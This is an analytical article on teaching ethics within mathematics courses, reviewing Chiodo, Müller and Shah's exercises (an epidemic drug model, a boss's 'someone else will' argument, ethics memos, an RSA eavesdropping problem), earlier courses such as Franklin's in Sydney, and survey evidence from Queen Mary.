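| 2/5 | 0 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.24 |
| 3/5 | 8/15 | 4/15 | 4/5 | 0.16 |

If a new drug cuts the death rate from 3/5 to 2/5, each patient is better off, but the population falls from 4/5 to 3/5 and deaths from the disease rise by half. Patients live longer with the drug, so they have more time to infect others. At a death rate of 3/5, most people escape the disease because many carriers die before they pass it on, whereas at 2/5 everyone catches it.

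A patient and the patient's parents would want the drug, but the head of a health service who looks only at the totals would not. Chiodo also asks his students what a drug company might say and what power a mathematician really has in such a decision.

The three chosen death rates do not include the worst case, a death rate of 3/7, which leaves the smallest population, 4/7. At lower death rates everyone catches the disease, so a milder disease leaves a larger population. The population also grows as the death rate rises above 3/7, and the disease dies out at 3/4.

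Chiodo also asks whether the choice is binary, and the equations suggest that it isn't. As long as infected and uninfected people coexist, the total population is δ/β. If the health service hands out the drug and also cuts the infection rate from 3/4 to 1/2, the population stays at 4/5, and if the rate falls below 1/2, the population grows. A drug that brought the death rate below 1/5 would also do more good than harm. The published solution notes that overall deaths also fall when the death rate is very low, but it doesn't consider cutting the infection rate and leaves students with the dilemma.

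Chiodo describes the 4/5 as the part of the original population that survives. This is misleading, because the model includes births. The figure is the population size at which births and deaths eventually balance, and it doesn't measure a person's chance of surviving an outbreak. The model also has no recovery, and the children of infected people are born infected. A student who refused to use such a model to justify withholding a drug would be giving a very good answer.

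### "If you don't do it, someone else will"

In the chapter on proofs, a boss gives you a task that may be illegal or unethical and adds, "If you don't do it, then someone else will." Students first put the sentence into symbols. If P(y) means "y will do it" and you are x, it becomes

¬P(x) ⇒ ∃y (y ≠ x and P(y))

The contrapositive is "If nobody else does it, then you will." The negation is "You won't do it, and nobody else will." The boss's sentence is equivalent to "Somebody will do it", so the boss has ruled out the negation without saying so or giving a reason.

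The solution makes the same point with socks. A bag holds one red sock and nine blue ones, and ten people may each draw one. If all ten draw, someone else will get the red sock if you don't, but if some of them decline, it may stay in the bag. At work, the chance that someone else will do a task you refuse depends on how many people are able to do it and have a reason to. Chiodo tells students in the first lecture that few mathematicians can do any particular specialised job, so a refusal has some effect.

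This is a good answer to a boss who is bluffing. But the solution even suggests that the probability of a replacement could be one in a hundred billion, which is unrealistically low for all but a few employers with a recruitment department. It doesn't deal with the harder case, in which a colleague really will do the work. The boss's claim is then true, but it still doesn't follow that you should do the work. Students have to judge whether the boss's argument is cogent, so a tutor can easily raise this point.

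A later exercise returns to the calculation that Chiodo found strange as an undergraduate. Students solve an equation for the movement of neutrons and find a critical radius. The last part is "What have you just done?", and the answer is a calculation behind the atomic bomb. Chiodo, Müller and Shah hope that students will read this question before they begin. Many probably won't, and those students may be the ones who remember it. In a physics exercise, students write a program to plot two equations and then guess what the curves describe, which is the path of a bomb falling from an aircraft.

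### Two memos

In the projects, students practise explaining ethical problems. One task is to write an "ethics memo", which sets out an issue for a boss or colleague in a page or two. Chiodo, Müller and Shah adapted the format from the policy memos that government advisers write. The student ranks the interests at stake as legal, vital or important, and then gives an analysis, realistic options, a recommendation and the first steps. Students should remember that doing less mathematics, or none, is often an option, and should avoid "sandwich memos", which put the writer's preferred option between two unreasonable ones.

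In the good example, an engineer called Richard Smith writes to a safety manager about a lake polluted with benzene. The lake helps supply water to seven million households. His team has calculated that the water will be safe on 3 April 2024, and he worries that the organisation will rely on this date. He explains that the calculation describes an average case, and that heavy rain could bring in clean water but also wash more benzene into the lake. He recommends arranging another water supply until at least 3 April, then testing the lake and reopening it only if it passes.

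The memo is clear and a manager could act on it, but it has flaws. Smith writes in March 2024 about a leak that he says began in November 2024. He also comes close to presenting his preferred option between two poor ones. It falls between testing daily and trusting the calculated date without testing the water, which nobody should do.

In the bad example, Alex writes to Steve about the oil pipe under the subject line "Caclulations". Under legal interests he writes "make sure we don't break laws, I guess", and he recommends building the pipe wherever it is cheapest. His value of x, 15.64, is correct. The notes for lecturers list 14 faults, from missing surnames to the lack of any ethical analysis, and suggest finding them as a student exercise. Students will enjoy this, but Alex's carelessness makes the faults too easy to spot. A polite, well-formatted memo that never mentioned the reef would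 be better practice.

Other projects take longer. In one, a group follows a scientific paper through the university's press office to the newspapers and tries to find where the reporting went wrong. Others are essays of 3,000 to 4,000 words on subjects such as the algorithm that graded English school-leavers in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled their exams. For this one, students have to explain why the public rejected the grades and whether anyone could have produced a reasonable algorithm.

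### Using the exercises in class

Chiodo, Müller and Shah advise lecturers to spend only 5 to 10 minutes on ethics at a time and to start with worked examples. They also advise lecturers to brief the tutors who will discuss the exercises, and to judge students' reasoning rather than their conclusions. A student can therefore get full marks whether or not they would distribute the drug, but should not get them for writing only "it depends".

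Lecturers should read an exercise closely before they use it, because at least one contains a mistake. This exercise is based on a problem about gassing a city that appeared in a German textbook during the Second World War and is quoted by Shulman. According to the comments, lecturers should not have students solve the original, and should use a harmless problem with the same mathematics instead. But the revised version swaps the two texts, so it tells students to read the harmless problem, about pesticides, and solve the one about the city.

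The publisher says the book requires students to engage with the ethics as part of their mathematical reasoning. This is true of some exercises. In one, students have to find the chance that Sam's child is colour-blind, given that neither of Sam's parents is. Many will assume that Sam is a man. A son of Sam's has an 8% chance of being colour-blind if Sam is a man, but about a 3.7% chance if Sam is a woman. Students who don't notice their assumption give an incomplete answer and lose marks.

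In many other exercises, students can do all the mathematics and ignore the ethics. One has them derive a law about the losses of two armies and then asks whether they would be comfortable working on such problems. Students can just write "yes" or skip the question. Another exercise has students calculate the Gini index and ends by asking whether it is a good measure of income inequality. Lecturers who want answers to such questions will probably have to give marks for them or bring them up in class.

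The comments could also steer the discussion. According to many of them, there is no right answer, but those on the drug problem include the line "Utilitarianism is great, unless you're on the losing end of it!" The stated aim of the "someone else will" exercise is to get students to show that the argument is flawed. A tutor who reads these comments just before a class may find it hard to treat the other side fairly. Kossak thinks that nobody can seriously discuss a particular ethical issue without at least acknowledging the general difficulties of ethics, and 5 to 10 minutes leave little time for that.

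The writers have made at least one exercise less leading. It asks which axioms for the whole numbers would feel natural to people who have words only for the first few numbers. In their 2023 paper, Müller and Chiodo wrote that these people "count differently". The revised version has "potentially count differently", and a hint asks whether people's vocabulary fully determines their ability to count.

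Shulman had just told a class that she wasn't trying to impose her values when a student swore under their breath. She asked why, and the student replied that they had signed up to learn mathematics and she was "imposing this ethics stuff". Shulman admitted that the student was right. She then asked the class to help her work out who benefited from what she was doing, who was harmed, and whether she should stop.

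An exercise on RSA, a widely used method of encryption, is less open to steering than most. Alice and Bob have different public keys that share a modulus N, and their colleagues always send both the same message m. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees the two encrypted copies, which are m raised to the powers e1 and e2, modulo N. Because e1 and e2 have no common factor, she can find whole numbers h and k with h·e1 + k·e2 = 1. She raises the first copy to the power h and the second to the power k, then multiplies the results modulo N to recover m.

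Students then have to say whom they would tell, and what. Most will want to warn Alice and Bob. In the next part, the eavesdropper is a police analyst and there is a warrant for Alice and Bob's arrest. Students then learn that the warrant comes from a country with a long history of human rights violations. According to the comments, Alice and Bob might still be charged with murder, on strong evidence.

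## Who has taken up the teaching, and does it work?

Shah's engineering students at Queen Mary University of London now meet two examples from Chiodo's teaching, the tea at the crime scene and the boss who says "someone else will". In *Beyond the Formula*, Shah describes online materials for two modules with 800 students in total. First-year students get problems about sustainability and second-year students get problems about ethics, along with posters and, since 2025–26, a practice quiz. After a pilot run, Shah rebuilt the materials with two undergraduates, Malmi Hirushima Mahagamage and Meherun Soud. The university lists both as co-investigators on the project, alongside Chiodo and Müller.

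This is the clearest case of someone teaching with the Cambridge exercises, and that person helped write them. Shah also reports invitations to run workshops at other universities, including Kent and University College London, but a workshop isn't evidence that anyone there later set the exercises.

The Queen Mary materials also aren't fully embedded in the teaching as Chiodo and Bursill-Hall imagined. They are optional reading on the module's website, so an engineer with no interest in ethics can skip them as easily as a Cambridge mathematician can skip the lectures. Some of Shah's students prefer this. One wrote that material outside the exam shouldn't take up class time, but another student wanted an ethical question at the end of every problem in the problem-solving classes.

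The exercises may never have appeared on the problem sheets of a Cambridge degree course. In 2019 Chiodo and Bursill-Hall called the idea a "modest proposal" and had a collection of questions ready for first- and second-year courses. But nobody seems to have reported a Cambridge degree course using them, and Chiodo doesn't mention one in the history that opens his notes of October 2026. There is no sign that even the course that the tea problem came from has used the ethical version.

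Other people have listed the exercises, apparently without using them. Climathiques, a teaching site hosted by the French national research organisation CNRS, has an entry for *Teaching Sources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics Exercises, Projects, and Handouts*, by Chiodo and Müller. The entry doesn't list Shah as an author, so it probably describes the first version, from 2023. A French lecturer could find the exercises there, but the entry has no comments.

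### The Australian course that came first

In their 2019 article, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall wrongly wrote of teaching ethics in mathematics that "no one has done it before", and that there were therefore no lecture notes or textbooks to build on. They had reason to know that others had already taught it.

James Franklin, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, had taught such a course for years. As he recounts in *A “Professional Issues and Ethics in Mathematics” course* (2005), the university decided in the mid-1990s that every undergraduate should study the professional issues and ethics of their subject. Most academics opposed the plan. Franklin was the only one in his school with some background in the humanities, and the head of school told him that the school wasn't desperate for someone to teach the course, but would be if he refused.

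The course was compulsory for all mathematics majors, with about 50 students and 27 contact hours. Franklin began with careers, showing the class job advertisements that asked for mathematics and also for teamwork and ethical behaviour. Visitors from industry took a quarter of the hours, and some of them had taken the course a year or two earlier. One told the class that he would have accepted a statistics job with a tobacco company if it would not have ruined his reputation. Franklin had doubts about this as an ethical position but did not think hearing it would harm the students.

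Students then worked in teams on a long essay and a class presentation. They chose their own topics, though Franklin banned a few that always produced dull essays, such as "Pi" and "The abacus". He also set a short test, mainly to encourage attendance.

Franklin says that most of the ethical issues in his course, such as conflicts of interest, confidentiality and insider trading, arise in any job that deals with data and ideas, not just in mathematics. The Cambridge lectures spend much more time on what can go wrong with the mathematics itself and on the habits of mathematicians. They may well have been the first of that kind, and Chiodo and Bursill-Hall could have defended that narrower claim. But a lecturer who wanted a precedent for assessing such a course, or for teaching reluctant students, could have found both in Franklin's article. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall even cite an article by Shulman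 about teaching ethics in mathematics classes, which had appeared 17 years earlier.

Franklin had also spoken at a conference on ethics in mathematics that Chiodo and Bursill-Hall organised in Cambridge in April 2018. Buell and Piercey, two American participants, mention his talk and his article "How I taught the world's only ethics in mathematics course" in *Ethics in Mathematics* (2019). He later worked with the Cambridge group. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2021) reviews several decades of scattered suggestions about ethics in mathematics, so the subject did have precedents. By 2026 Chiodo was describing his course more carefully, as one of the few lasting examples of ethics teaching for mathematicians.

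Franklin's course ended in 2012, according to Buell and Piercey. It existed because of a university policy, whereas the Cambridge course has had no such policy and has depended on Chiodo, who has given all the lectures. British mathematics departments may now feel more outside pressure to teach ethics. Pritchard notes that in 2023 the Quality Assurance Agency, which publishes statements of what British degrees should involve, included ethics in its statement for mathematics.

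### Parallel courses, and what they owe to Cambridge

Several mathematicians came to the subject by other routes. Pritchard's workshops at Strathclyde predate Chiodo's first ethics lecture. They were supposed to cover funding, publication and careers, but the best discussions were about how one should behave. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, the mathematics faculty and the department of peace and conflict studies found while working together that they needed a course on ethics in mathematics. Koeller, in *Experiences teaching About Ethics in Math via Peace Studies*, describes "Math for Good and Evil", which she has taught with the peace scholar Lowell Ewert since 2019. The course draws students from mathematics, computer science, peace studies and many other programmes.

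Allison Miller's course was much smaller, meeting for an hour a week for one credit. Her *A Mini-seminar on Ethics in Mathematics* lists the topics as cryptography, algorithms and big data, and the role of mathematics in public life. The Cambridge lectures also cover the first two, but these are such obvious choices that the overlap isn't evidence of borrowing. Matthew Cordes taught a course at ETH Zurich in 2023, and it is also unclear what, if anything, he took from Cambridge.

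The influence is easier to trace in the United States. Buell and Piercey left the 2018 conference convinced that mathematicians needed to talk about ethics and how to teach it. They argued that students could treat a single course as a formality, and that ethics should be taught throughout the curriculum, including in calculus and linear algebra. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall made a similar proposal later that year.

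The Americans then developed their own materials. Buell and Piercey worked with Rochelle Tractenberg of Georgetown University to compare the codes of conduct of statisticians and computer scientists with guidance from two American mathematical societies. They asked a national sample of people who use mathematics what they thought of the result, and arrived at 44 "proto-guidelines" for ethical practice.

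Forty-four guidelines are a lot for a student to take in, so *Helping Students Deal with Ethical Reasoning* (Walk and Tractenberg, 2024) turns them into a pack of cards, with suits for general conduct, membership of the profession, scholarship and leadership. Each student researches a few jobs before class and then gets seven cards. One player describes a job, and each of the others plays the guideline that someone in that job would most need to remember. Stephen Walk has tried an early version with final-year students at St. Cloud State University in Minnesota.

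Walk and Tractenberg also find places for ethics in what calculus lecturers already do. Lecturers ask students to check that the conditions of a theorem hold, that an approximation is good enough, and that a model suits the situation. Somebody who skips these checks at work can hurt people. Students can't learn whom a model leaves out from these checks alone, so Walk and Tractenberg add a separate step where students list everyone with an interest in a decision and what each could gain or lose.

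The US National Science Foundation funded a project by Buell, Piercey and Tractenberg from September 2022 to August 2025. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Normalizing Ethical Reasoning in Mathematics as a Foundation for Ethical STEM* (2023), lecturers would write and test materials for their own courses, and the project would assess whether the materials measurably affected students' attitudes. This is a better question than anyone has asked about the Cambridge lectures, but the 2023 description came too early to include an answer.

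### What the Cambridge students' reactions can show

The Cambridge lectures seem to have no public attendance figures. The Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Society calls the advanced course a "small-group discussion series", which suggests that few students take it. Chiodo has noticed that students who find their own reason for studying the subject are more likely to stay with the course. Others evidently leave, and it would be useful to know how many and why.

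The applause and emails of October 2015 came before there was a course, so they can't show that it works. But they are better evidence than most of what followed in one respect, because those students had not come to hear about ethics and stayed anyway. It is fair to conclude that the subject was new to many of them and that ordinary mathematics students will listen to it for nine minutes.

Later praise comes from a narrower group, the students who treated the lectures like a regular course by attending all of them, taking notes and doing the reading. Chiodo reports that they gained a lot and that several called it one of the most valuable courses of their degree. He passes these remarks on to each new class to encourage them to do the reading. There is no reason to doubt these students, but those who do voluntary reading for a voluntary course are the most likely to value it, and Chiodo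 has presumably not heard from those who left after the second week.

The before-and-after answers from the first lecture have other problems besides Chiodo's steering. They are given for the class as a whole, so three or four talkative students could account for most of the change. Some students also start with more to say than "Nothing". Chiodo's list of typical answers at the beginning of the lecture includes "Mathematics can give false objectivity" and the worry that someone else might misuse a mathematician's work, both of which would fit among the answers from the end.

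Yasmine and Siewert give the fullest account by participants. It shows that a group can discuss bus timetables in detail for 15 hours, but it can't show whether the group would have spotted the same problems without the course. Yasmine and Siewert were also close to the project. Chiodo thanks Yasmine in his notes for suggestions about the lecture on law, and the account, which is on the Society's website, ends by inviting readers to join the next course.

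They say that the most valuable part was hearing how people from other disciplines answered the same questions. A mathematics student who does the exercises on an ordinary problem sheet and then discusses them with a mathematics tutor would not hear those answers.

### The survey at Queen Mary

Shah reports that, of 188 responses from second-year students, 70% agreed that the ethics materials made them want to learn more, 22% were neutral and 8% disagreed. Of 140 responses from first-years about sustainability, 80% were open to learning more and 20% were unsure. Shah also found that most of the students had not previously connected either subject with mathematics.

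These are encouraging results from engineers, who did not choose their module for its ethics. But even if all 328 responses came from different students in a single year, 472 of the 800 students didn't reply, and students who ignored the materials had little reason to fill in a form about them. The second-years were also responding to a broad statement, that they wanted to learn more about ethics in mathematics "or its impact in the real world", so a student who only wanted more applications could agree.

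The quiz is harder to interpret. About 74% of the 140 students who took it scored at least eight out of ten, which Shah takes as a sign that they had read the posters thoroughly. Nobody gave the quiz to students who hadn't seen the posters, so many may have been able to guess the answers. 68 students got nine out of ten and only two got full marks, so there was probably one question that nearly everybody got wrong. The cause could be the students, the posters or the question, and is worth investigating.

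Shah also reports that student satisfaction with the module rose from 67% to 82% over three years. But students were rating the whole module, including its lectures and exams. Without a comparison to a similar module that did not use the new materials, there is no way to tell how much of the rise the materials caused.

The written comments are more informative about the exercises, which is useful for a lecturer choosing what to try first. Several students singled out the boss and the tea, and one asked for less mathematics and more questions like the one about the boss. Another said they couldn't have solved the problems without the solutions, but didn't mind.

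Kossak doubts that anyone learns to act ethically from a course, and none of the evidence from Cambridge or Queen Mary resolves that doubt. Testing it would require following students into their jobs. Franklin's evidence comes slightly closer, because his course was compulsory and former students told him it was relevant to their work. He describes his students' evaluations as "reasonably good" but gives no figures.

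### A different course for each place

Chiodo writes that students in another university or country will need a different course, so a lecturer elsewhere should not copy the Cambridge course as it stands. He relies on a 2025 paper with Müller, *Ethical and Sustainable Mathematics Is Localised*, which argues that global approaches fail and that practices have to fit their own culture. In *The Ethical Turn in Mathematics Education* (2026), Müller describes a tension between ethics, which he considers inherently local, and the belief that mathematics is universal, neutral and pure.

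The tension is real but easy to overstate. The epidemic model has the same solutions in Lagos as in London, and the trick with the pens should work anywhere. But countries differ in who decides about the drug, what patients can afford, and whether there is a National Health Service for a student to imagine running. The lecture on law would need the most rewriting, and the British care homes might mean little to students who have never seen one.

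Chiodo has divided his notes into self-contained units that lecturers can select and rearrange. In 2019 he and Bursill-Hall suggested that seminars, project courses or compulsory modules might suit other universities better, and that students who combine mathematics with physics or computer science need different cases. Teaching for computer scientists may not have to start by proving that ethical issues exist. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Ethics of mathematics*, a speaker at the 2018 conference describes his course for second-year computer science students, who have to study ethics anyway. He teaches ethics together with economics and law, and uses game theory to explain why a society needs rules.

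At Queen Mary, adapting the material was useful but difficult. One student liked the questions about natural disasters because they fitted a degree in sustainable engineering. Although two undergraduates had helped to write the materials, a first-year still asked for problems that used only school mathematics.

Adaptation also makes it harder to apply evidence from one course to another. If Müller and Chiodo are right, a good result with engineers reading posters in London is only a weak reason to expect one from eight lectures to mathematicians in Cambridge, and vice versa. Each university that changes the course would have to check whether its own version works.
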